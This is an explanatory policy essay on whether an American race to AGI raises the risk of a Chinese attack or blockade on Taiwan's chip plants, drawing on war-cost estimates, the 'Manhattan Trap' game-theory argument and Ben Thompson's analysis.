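# Risk of war over Taiwan as an argument against racing China to AGI

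## How an AGI race and a war over Taiwan could be connected

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the coast of China. Its factories make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all the chips American companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Many American officials and AI companies want the United States to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, before China does. Some critics of that race argue that it makes a war over Taiwan more likely. Some advocates answer that losing the race would be worse for Taiwan and for peace.

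### The race and the claim

In the American policy debate, "racing to AGI" covers both speeding up American AI and slowing down China's. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) finds that people in both parties support racing because they believe AGI may arrive within a few years and whoever has it first could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", said that neither country could "take the risk that the other one will develop a decisive advantage". The effort to speed up American AI consists largely of building data centres, on which American companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. The effort to slow China down relies mainly on export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration imposed sweeping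 controls, and the Trump administration has since relaxed some of them.

It is uncertain how far China's leaders see themselves as racing to AGI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi Jinping thinks AGI is imminent, and they see Chinese policy leaning towards uses of AI in robotics, industry and the armed forces.

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AGI race. The island has had its own government since Chiang Kai-shek lost the Chinese civil war and fled there about 75 years ago. Officials in Beijing call it an "inalienable part" of China, while the government in Taipei holds that only the island's inhabitants may decide its future, Antena 3 reported in *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește*. When Xi met Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he warned that mishandling "the Taiwan question" could lead to conflict.

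The United States cut official ties with Taipei in 1979 and has since followed a policy of strategic ambiguity, declining to say publicly whether it would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. Chinese planners therefore have to allow for American intervention, but Taiwanese politicians cannot count on it. Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its protection, then returned to strategic ambiguity in office.

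The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, as summarised by Focus Taiwan, describes Chinese options against Taiwan ranging from coercion short of war to a full landing, the most decisive and riskiest option. In an invasion, Chinese troops would cross the strait and occupy the island, probably after a large missile campaign and with a blockade in place. In a blockade alone, ships and aircraft would stop Taiwan's trade until its government gave in. This might begin quietly, with the Chinese coast guard "inspecting" cargo under a new customs rule. China could also launch missile strikes alone, to punish or disable Taiwan without trying to hold ground.

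A blockade of Taiwan could leave its fabs (the plants that make chips) intact but idle. Strikes or an invasion might wreck them even if nobody aimed at them, because many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industry.

### What American AI buys from Taiwan

The most detailed public figures come from a February report by Bloomberg Economics, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) earns 70% of the world's revenue from making chips that other firms design. Based on 2024 capacity data, Taiwan as a whole makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

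For AI the share is higher than 62%, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put it at virtually all of the leading chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design these chips, and TSMC makes the great majority of Nvidia's most powerful ones in Taiwan. TSMC began making Nvidia chips in Arizona in 2025, but they still had to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one working unit.

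Assembling packaged chips into servers also depends on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reported in September 2026 that Nvidia's current platform, Vera Rubin, depends on 150 Taiwanese partners. It also reported that AMD's Helios system relies on the packaging firms ASE and Siliconware and the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, and that OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, the first chip of its own. A fab in Arizona therefore replaces only one link in the supply chain, and moving the rest will take years.

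For a long time, many analysts thought the world's need for Taiwan's chips, including China's, deterred an attack on the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield." Export controls weaken the deterrent that comes from China's own need, because China loses less from a halt in production if it can no longer buy the best chips.

### Four routes from a race to a war

A race to AGI could lead to a war over Taiwan in four ways:

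- Cut-off: China destroys or blockades the fabs so that American companies lose their chips and American AI slows down.
- Seizure: China takes the island in order to use the fabs for its own AI.
- Early attack: Chinese leaders who already want Taiwan move sooner than they otherwise would, because they expect an American lead in AI to leave them much weaker later.
- Spillover: a state sabotages an AI project somewhere else, and the retaliation grows into fighting in the Taiwan Strait.

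These links are easy to confuse, and the evidence for them is uneven. The case that China would invade to seize Taiwan's chip plants looks weakest. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before language models became important, and that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from having chips made at foreign plants, including TSMC's. A government that planned to capture those plants for its AI industry would have little reason to reduce the industry's reliance on them. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) takes seizure more seriously. It argues that Beijing would try to take much of the island's industry intact, and calls the case of TSMC "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms maker that fell into German hands before the Second World War. But engineers may not work under siege, and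 Bloomberg Economics adds that Washington might extend its export controls to a captured Taiwan.

The case for cut-off is stronger. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders came to fear an insurmountable American lead, an attack on Taiwan might look like a way to gain the island and level the AI contest at once. They add that this incentive is strongest now, because an attack would hurt American AI less as TSMC becomes able to make and finish more chips abroad. They still think politics will remain the main factor in any Chinese decision, with AI an additional one. Their argument is about incentives, and they cite no Chinese official who has reasoned this way.

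Early attack would still apply, in weaker form, if Taiwan made no chips. It underlies the Manhattan Trap argument that racing gives the other side a reason to attack. Spillover could happen even if China did not want Taiwan, because it requires only a dispute between two nuclear powers whose forces already operate close together there.

### Baseline risk and added risk

All four routes add to a danger that exists anyway. The *baseline risk* is the chance of a war over Taiwan that would exist without an AGI race. The *added risk* is the change in that chance, up or down, that racing causes:

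added risk = P(war, with a race) − P(war, without a race)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war over ten years is 10% without a race and 12% with one. Only the two percentage points that racing adds would then count against it. A critic who cites the whole 12% overstates the objection sixfold, because the other ten points would remain without a race. Racing could also reduce the risk, and some of its advocates think it does because they expect an American lead to deter an attack.

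In practice, the baseline risk of war is hard to separate from any risk that racing adds. The United States has restricted chip sales and built data centres for years, so any current estimate includes whatever racing has already contributed. The evidence below is still the best available guide to the baseline.

### How likely a war is

In their latest Annual Threat Assessment, of 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), they also judged that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as having "a high risk of failure". Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators the same day that China is building the ability to seize the island by force but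 probably prefers to unify peacefully. Late in 2025 the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times (2026). This is compatible with the agencies' judgment because the Pentagon was describing China's military capability and the agencies were describing its plans. Those plans can change much faster than the capability.

The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the public version of the assessment analyses only an invasion, although China has other military options. This gap matters for the AI argument because China could cut off the fabs without invading.

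The main public assessments of the risk of war over Taiwan give no numerical forecasts, and they range too widely, from "low" to "likely", to support a precise claim about how much racing adds to that risk. Gabbard gave no probability. Bloomberg Economics ranks five scenarios for the next five years in words. It gives both war and a total blockade a low probability, considers a further rise in tension the most likely outcome, and says the risk of conflict is moving "only one way: up". Collins and Erickson are much more pessimistic. They expect an attempt at annexation before 2030 unless the United States strengthens deterrence substantially, though they wrote two years before the latest assessment.

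Chinese naval activity in autumn 2026 suggests more pressure on Taiwan. On 28 October Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map of more than 30 Chinese navy ships and almost 20 vessels from the coast guard and other agencies between the East China Sea and the Philippines. By 3 November he counted over 100, according to El Español's *China despliega más de cien buques en el Pacífico* (2026). Ships from three of China's five regional commands took part, along with the aircraft carrier *Liaoning*. Taiwanese security officials said the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025, China's last named exercise against the island, and thought it rehearsed a blockade and strikes on other countries' forces, according to UA.News' *Taiwan says China held drills involving more than 100 vessels*. China called the carrier's drills routine.

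These counts come from one party to the dispute and cover the whole western Pacific. Air activity, by contrast, has fallen. Taiwan's defence ministry reported 49 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours on 3 November, the highest daily number of 2026, but the year's total up to then was 2,335, about 49% below the same period of 2025. China has moved some of its pressure from the air to the sea, and it is hard to tell from that alone whether an attack has become more likely.

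Whether China could take Taiwan is disputed. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that it cannot and will not soon be able to. Digi24's *Ce s-ar întâmpla dacă China ar ataca Taiwanul* describes his argument at length. In his view, a government intent on conquering Taiwan would have bought thousands of landing craft, but China spent its money on aircraft carriers, satellites and long-range missiles. Generals trained for land war still dominate its forces.

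Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replies that Blair counts only the navy's landing ships. The Chinese military has repeatedly practised launching armoured vehicles from converted civilian ferries. China has also built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters in roughly the time that the US Air Force built 22 at its bases in the region. Shugart claims that China may already have a plausible path to success, not that it would win. For now, Taiwan's defence ministry is closer to Blair's view, and in September it judged China's joint landing capability still inadequate. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *New report shows PLA prioritizing joint island-landing capabilities* expected the programmes to be completed in stages between 2030 and 2035.

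If Blair is right, China will not be able to seize Taiwan for years. But he accepts that China can do massive damage to the island at any time, and either that or a blockade would be enough to cut off the supply of chips. He and Shugart agree that force short of invasion would be unlikely to achieve China's political aims, but neither considers whether China might use it to slow American AI.

### What a war would cost

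The $10 trillion figure used in this debate comes from a January 2024 Bloomberg Economics study, which The Day reprinted as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Bloomberg's February 2026 report raised it slightly, to about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in the first year of a war between the United States and China. This estimate includes losses from chip shortages, disrupted trade and falling markets. In June 2026, CNA reported a newer Bloomberg figure of just over 8% of world output, with a loss of about $2 trillion for the European Union (*彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元*). The best current estimate is a first-year cost of 8% to 10% of world output, and the February report has the fullest published workings.

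| First-year change in output (February 2026 estimates) | War | Blockade lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% (assumed from other wars) | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

The figures in the war column are based on optimistic assumptions: the fighting stays in Asia and the western Pacific, neither power strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. They also don't count deaths. The economists estimate that the world's loss would exceed 15% if every industry that depends on chips stopped.

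If the $10.6 trillion estimate is right, each percentage point of added war risk has an expected cost of about $106 billion in lost output, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear escalation. Racing may also make a war more costly even if it does nothing to cause one. Bloomberg Economics warns that American markets and investment now depend so heavily on optimism about AI that losing Taiwan's fabs could cause a crash that its model does not capture.

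The table is also relevant to the cut-off route, because China loses a larger share of its output than the United States does in both scenarios. On these estimates, if China blockaded Taiwan for a year to slow American AI, it would lose almost three times as large a share of its output as the United States would.

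## "The Manhattan Trap": racing gives the other side a reason to attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most developed case that racing could provoke an early attack. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford wrote it in December 2024, a month after a commission that reports to Congress on China had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They start from the premises of people who want to race, without claiming the premises are true, and try to show that those premises make racing too dangerous.

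### From the premises to a first strike

According to "The Manhattan Trap", the case for racing needs two premises. The first is that superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Its lead would be so large that a rival's forces, including nuclear ones, would no longer deter it. The second is that states know this and act rationally to protect their own survival, a view of international politics called defensive realism. If superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, the loser could catch up. If China did not know about the advantage, it would have no motive to race, and the United States would have no need to hurry.

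The premise about military advantage holds only if the gain defeats nuclear deterrence and comes too fast for rivals to match it or interfere. This is why Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and its rivals could do the same.

The United States might well win an all-out war with China, but its fear of losing a major city protects China. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, that protection would disappear. Chinese leaders who accepted this reasoning would have to see the American project as a threat to their state's survival. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of the argument, says they face a "stark choice" between permanent subordination and military action.

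Military action need not mean full nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against American data centres and fabs, and gamble that Washington would keep its response limited. The rival would have to act before the system was finished, since by assumption nothing could deter the owner afterwards. This would be a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is only limited reassurance, because its nuclear build-up has made some observers doubt the promise and a conventional or cyber strike would not break it.

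The paper offers little evidence that a government would reason this way. Katzke and Futerman point to Chinese strategists who want the two powers to remain vulnerable to each other, and to a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly fought the leader. But players in a war game don't risk losing real cities, and whether states in this position do attack is a separate, historical question.

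### Ignorance, secrecy and confidence

Katzke and Futerman allow three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean.
- The United States hides how far its project has got.
- China expects to win the race itself.

"The Manhattan Trap" rejects the possibility that China does not understand AGI's value, because that would remove the reason to race. Advocates want the United States to hurry because China understands that value and is pursuing AGI. This is a good reply to someone who says that China is racing now, but it works less well against someone who expects China to recognize AGI's value later and wants the United States to be far ahead by then.

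Critics of racing also have trouble explaining why China would attack if its leaders do not take superintelligence seriously. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no AGI race is under way, because governments invest little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still move between countries, and many leading models are open for anyone to download. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But if Chinese leaders do not take superintelligence seriously enough to race for it, they probably do not fear it enough to start a war. Rendall and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now and think this lowers the risk of preventive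 war.

The critics can still reply that racing would change Beijing's mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state races, its rival concludes that it must race too, so believing in a race can start one. Some Chinese businesses already talk as if they are in a race. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). On this view, the danger of war is small at first and grows as the race becomes harder to ignore.

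Katzke and Futerman argue that the project would be too large to keep secret. China could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Spying also creates a dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can get in, China can copy the work and shrink the American lead, but if they can't, force becomes China's remaining option.

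Hiding a project may be easier than this suggests. A government could put a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Even if the building is visible, outsiders cannot easily tell how capable the AI inside it is. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that detection would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power.

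But hiding a project prevents an attack only if the rival takes silence to mean that nothing is happening. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. China could attack a project that was years from success. Easy concealment also weakens the alternative to racing, because a state that can hide a project can cheat on an agreement.

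Katzke and Futerman accept that confidence about the race would stop China from attacking, but only if the race were so close that both sides put almost everything into speed. Neither side would then have the extra time for safety that advocates of racing expect a lead to provide.

"The Manhattan Trap" assumes here that only the prospect of winning would reassure China, but staying close might be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a follower could stay close, including that catching up may be cheaper than advancing the frontier and that AI companies cannot keep a determined state from stealing their models. They rate the companies' security in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale. If Beijing expects to stay a few months behind and thinks that gap is too short to be decisive, it has little reason to start a war. This is the most plausible way out of the trap,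 and it depends on the United States not getting too far ahead.

### The trust dilemma and its arithmetic

Katzke and Futerman describe other dangers besides war. A race would leave little time to learn how to control a system that, by assumption, could defeat any army. If the system did stay under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the country.

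"The Manhattan Trap" concedes that a state might still choose to build. In its example, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead. To reverse that choice, the risk of war would have to add ten percentage points to the total chance of disaster from racing. A limited war over Taiwan would be less bad than national defeat, so its probability would have to be higher still.

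Advocates often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. They illustrate this with payoffs, where a higher number is a better result for the state that is choosing:

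| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's text requires the order above, but its printed table can also be read the other way round, with 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

Let *p* be the chance, in one state's view, that its rival will hold back. The expected payoffs are:

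holding back = 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

racing = 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above 1/9. So a state should keep its word even if it thinks its rival is only 12% likely to do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could survive imperfect verification.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is *T* and the other numbers stay the same, holding back pays when *p* exceeds 1/(11 − *T*):

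| Payoff for racing alone | Trust needed before holding back pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 (11%) |
| 5 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 9 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 9.5 | 2/3 (67%) |
| above 10 | no level is enough: a prisoner's dilemma |

The danger of attack matters because it lowers the payoff from racing while China holds back. Suppose that payoff would be 10.5 if nobody struck first. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would do better to race even if it trusted China to hold back. If the danger of a Chinese strike cut the payoff to 9, the United States should hold back whenever it thought China more likely than not to do the same. But if other dangers had already cut the payoff to 2, the risk of war would hardly affect the decision. Katzke and Futerman do not say how much the risk of war lowers the payoff, so their numbers are not enough to judge how much a war over Taiwan should count.

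Their numbers also leave a state that holds back while its rival races only one point worse off than if it had raced too. Yet their argument assumes that falling under a rival's power is among the worst things that can happen to a state. Katzke and Futerman can defend the small gap by saying that a mutual race is nearly as bad, but an advocate of racing would disagree. If holding back alone were worth −20 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be 72% confident that its rival would hold back, up from 11%, for holding back to be the better choice.

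Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates and change one payoff at a time:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
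| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They list preventive war as one of five separate ways AI might cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The threat of attack also makes them doubt that the winner could dominate, because a rival might use sabotage or missiles to stop a leader from getting far enough ahead.

These changes are not enough to make restraint attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once being the only one to race is worth 3. But racing still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices are worth 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Holding back is worth the risk only when the benefits of cooperation are included. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance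 that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-third is just an illustration. But their case does depend on cooperation, so it is only as strong as the chance that Washington and Beijing can make an agreement work.

Roussel and colleagues tested the same question with a fuller model, in a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two states can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which is safe but slower. The model turns on how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the value of winning safely. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that the stronger side would win. The formulas in the appendix then give these results:

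- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller prize therefore makes a pause easier to keep. In the model, when one state is well ahead, it can also pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

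No state in this model attacks another, so the fear of losing control can be enough to justify mutual restraint, even without a war over Taiwan. If a state racing alone also had to fear an attack, a weaker fear of losing control would make restraint attractive.

### The missing step to Taiwan

Katzke and Futerman never mention Taiwan, and neither do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The targets Katzke and Futerman have in mind are American data centres and fabs. A Chinese strike on American soil would be a war, but not one over Taiwan.

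Paul Triolo, a critic of American chip controls, made a similar argument to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He thought that fear of an American lead might push Beijing into action against Taiwan "that it would not otherwise have considered". He attributes this added risk to export controls and to the American belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. He cites no Chinese source for this, and he thinks officials in Beijing have probably not worked out what the American belief implies.

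To get from the Manhattan Trap to Taiwan, one more premise is needed: Chinese leaders must expect an attack on Taiwan to set back the American project enough to justify the cost. The reasoning can be written as a condition. Attacking Taiwan looks worthwhile to Beijing when

*r* × *L* + *B* > *K*

Here *r* is how much the attack would reduce the chance of American dominance, *L* is how bad that dominance would be for China, *B* is what Beijing would gain from taking or coercing Taiwan apart from any effect on the race, and *K* is China's expected losses from the war. Without a race, *r* × *L* is zero, and the baseline risk depends on *B* and *K*. The race adds *r* × *L* to China's expected gain from attacking.

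Taiwan might be a more tempting target than the ones Katzke and Futerman name. Bombing a data centre in America would gain China nothing beyond slowing American AI, and it would invite retaliation against Chinese territory. China has wanted Taiwan for decades, and a blockade might do it less harm than a strike on the United States would.

The condition also implies that a race is most dangerous when Chinese leaders are already close to attacking. In an invented example, China would lose 100 from a war and 1,000 from American dominance. If Beijing values Taiwan at 90, an attack becomes worthwhile once it cuts the chance of American dominance by more than one percentage point. If Beijing values Taiwan at 40, the cut has to be more than six points. The American intelligence assessment of March 2026 suggests that Chinese leaders are not close to attacking.

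The weak point is *r*, because a war over Taiwan would stop new chips from arriving but leave the chips already in American data centres running. Triolo himself wrote in the Cairo Review that both countries had enough computing power for at least the next two generations of models. Chinese leaders would be most frightened when superintelligence was close, but cutting off new chips would achieve the most several years earlier, when they would have less reason to believe in the threat. The premise holds best if superintelligence is clearly coming but still requires years of building much larger data centres. If it arrives quickly and with existing chips, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to help China.

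Rendall and colleagues argue that the race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war, whatever started the crisis. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide, and uncertainty about whose AI was better could lead both sides to expect victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already described some of the dangers: autonomous weapons that destroy command posts, AI that finds hidden submarines and missiles, and decisions made too fast for leaders to use a hotline.

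This version of the argument does not need Beijing to care about chips. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious crisis over ten years, and a race raises the chance that such a crisis becomes a war from 25% to 30%. The overall chance of war then rises from 10% to 12%. These figures are hypothetical, but a small change in how leaders behave in a crisis could add the kind of risk critics have in mind.

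The evidence remains thin. Rendall and colleagues discuss Taiwan in two sentences and cite three works in support, one of which is Triolo's essay. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, have also become more cautious about predicting deliberate attack. In 2025 they listed preventive war among the credible catastrophic risks, but in the 2026 paper with Rendall they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" unless the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

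### States, leaders and companies

All these models treat a country as one person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that an American government has to win an election every four years. Leaders may therefore choose to race even if it would be bad for the country in the long run. The companies that build AI have even less reason to consider the damage from a war, since they would keep the profits from winning but share the damage with everyone else.

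This objection applies most to extreme concentration of power, which is a disaster for citizens but may look attractive to leaders who expect to hold the power. That danger should not lower the payoff for such leaders, so racing alone would be worth more to them than Katzke and Futerman suppose. War and loss of control threaten leaders too, so if leaders care mostly about themselves, restraint depends more on those two dangers, and the risk of war becomes a larger part of the argument.

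### If AI advances gradually

AI may improve too smoothly for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

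Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would probably not produce a decisive advantage. They can accept this objection because, without that advantage, racing isn't worthwhile. This answers people who want to race to dominate. But many supporters of American AI simply want economic growth or a general technological lead, and the Manhattan Trap argument does little to rebut them. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general lead without racing to superintelligence.

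Gradual progress would make war less likely only if leaders believed it was gradual. Triolo argues in the Cairo Review that the perception of being behind may matter more than the real balance. A Chinese government that wrongly expected a sudden American breakthrough would have the same motive to attack as one that expected it correctly.

### Consequences for chips, data centres and talks

If fear of domination might provoke an attack, the easiest remedy is to stop promising domination. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote of using AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such language gives Chinese planners a reason to fear domination, and American leaders could drop it without closing any data centres. Changing the language would not be enough by itself, because Beijing would want some evidence that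 the United States meant it.

Most new data centres serve ordinary uses, and the argument does not condemn them, but China may not be able to tell them apart from those built for a race to AGI. AI Frontiers counts Stargate, a private plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, as a move towards a race. A buildout that outsiders could inspect would be less threatening than a secret one of the same size.

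Export controls are harder to judge. They widen the American lead, which makes China less confident that it can keep up and gives it a stronger motive to strike. Triolo would reduce controls on some technologies, such as the chips used to run finished models, and the United States has since allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. But looser controls narrow that lead, and a very close race leaves less room for safety. The risk of war is a good reason not to use controls to keep China permanently far behind, but it is not a sufficient reason to abolish them.

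The case for talks is stronger because they could reduce both the fear of attack and the fear of losing control. How much confidence an agreement would have to provide depends on the payoffs. If 11% is enough, satellite images, outside auditors and whistleblowers might provide it. If holding back alone would be a disaster and the threshold is nearer 72%, the two governments would need to let each other see much more.

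## Ben Thompson's case that an American lead makes Taiwan's chip plants a target

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a newsletter about technology companies, supplies the link to Taiwan that the Manhattan Trap lacks. He has lived in Taipei off and on for about two decades and admits that this biases him. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in February 2025, he argued that American policy was making TSMC's plants a more attractive target, because China was coming to need them less while American AI needed them more. Unlike most people worried about Taiwan, he would sell China the chips that Washington has tried to keep from it.

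### Two reasons for China to wait

Thompson starts with two reasons China has had for leaving Taiwan alone. Chinese companies needed TSMC's chips, and a war would almost certainly wreck its plants. Waiting has also been prudent because China's military strength and manufacturing have grown relative to America's every year.

He thinks American policy has weakened both reasons. Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018, and in 2020 it barred Huawei from using TSMC. Thompson warned then that cutting China off would reduce TSMC's value as a deterrent. By 2025 Chinese firms were getting by with efficient models such as DeepSeek's and with Huawei's Ascend chips, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. American AI companies still relied on TSMC for nearly everything.

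If the United States seems likely to develop military AI while China is cut off from the chips needed to match it, China's position gets worse each year it waits, which gives it a reason to move against Taiwan sooner.

Both points fit the condition for an attack given earlier, *r* × *L* + *B* > *K*. Export controls lower *K*, China's losses from a war, because China loses less if TSMC stops production. They can also raise *r*, the amount by which an attack reduces the chance of American dominance, because a high chance can fall further.

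Taiwan also makes more of the older, simpler chips used in cars and refrigerators than anyone else, and China is building its own plants to make them. Thompson expects the United States to find these chips harder to replace than the most advanced ones, because Intel is only a few years behind TSMC at the leading edge but abandoned its older plants long ago. An attack could therefore hurt American industry well beyond AI.

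### Missiles without an invasion

Thompson sharpened the argument in January 2026, after Dario Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on plants in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". In March, he said on the online talk show TBPN that bombing TSMC would then become "optimal" despite all the consequences. He was discussing *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), his essay on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

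Using missiles avoids the hardest part of a war over Taiwan, which is landing an army. Even Dennis Blair, who doubts that China can conquer the island, accepts that China could do massive damage there at any time. But a strike without an invasion would not give Beijing control of Taiwan, and it would make the peaceful unification that Chinese leaders probably prefer much harder.

Under that condition, *B* would fall to zero or below, so the strike's effect on the AI race alone would have to justify it. In the earlier invented example, with *B* at zero, an attack would have to cut the chance of American dominance by more than ten percentage points, compared with one percentage point when Beijing valued Taiwan at 90.

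In the January version, China also acts too late. Once the United States has AI that makes it unassailable, the chips that run that AI are already installed, and the United States could retaliate with little to fear. The February 2025 version avoids this problem because China acts on the mere prospect of such AI. How early China would have to act depends on how much new chips add to the ones already installed.

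### What an attack would delay

An attack on TSMC would stop the flow of new chips but leave the stock of installed ones running. Invented numbers show what follows:

- An American project starts with 10 million chips, and its stock doubles every year.
- Better software doubles what each chip can do every year.
- The project succeeds when it has the equivalent of 640 million of today's chips.

The project's computing power quadruples every year, from 10 million to 40 million, 160 million and then 640 million, so it succeeds after three years. If an attack stops all new chips, only the software keeps improving, and computing power doubles each year instead.

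The last column of the table allows for rebuilding. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the column assumes a three-year gap, after which the stock resumes doubling every year.

| When the attack comes | Chips installed by then | Delay if no new chips arrive | Delay if replacement plants open after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 3 years | 1.5 years |
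| After 1 year | 20 million | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| After 2 years | 40 million | 1 year | 1 year |
| After 2.5 years | 57 million | 6 months | 6 months |
| After 3 years | 80 million | none | none |

Without replacement plants, the attack doubles the project's remaining time, so it gains China three years if it comes three years before success but only six months if it comes six months before. If replacement plants open three years after the attack, they limit the gain to a year and a half. Three years is optimistic, since the United States would also have to replace Taiwan's packaging and server assembly.

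The advantage of attacking early depends on software continuing to improve. If software did not improve, a three-year gap in chip supply would delay the project by three years even if the gap began just before the project was due to finish. If AI systems sped up software research, an attack would gain China less than the table suggests.

The American government could also pool the country's chips. Suppose the project's 10 million chips were only a quarter of the total, and the government took over the rest after an attack. An attack one year into the project would then cause no delay, because the larger stock would make up for the missing chips.

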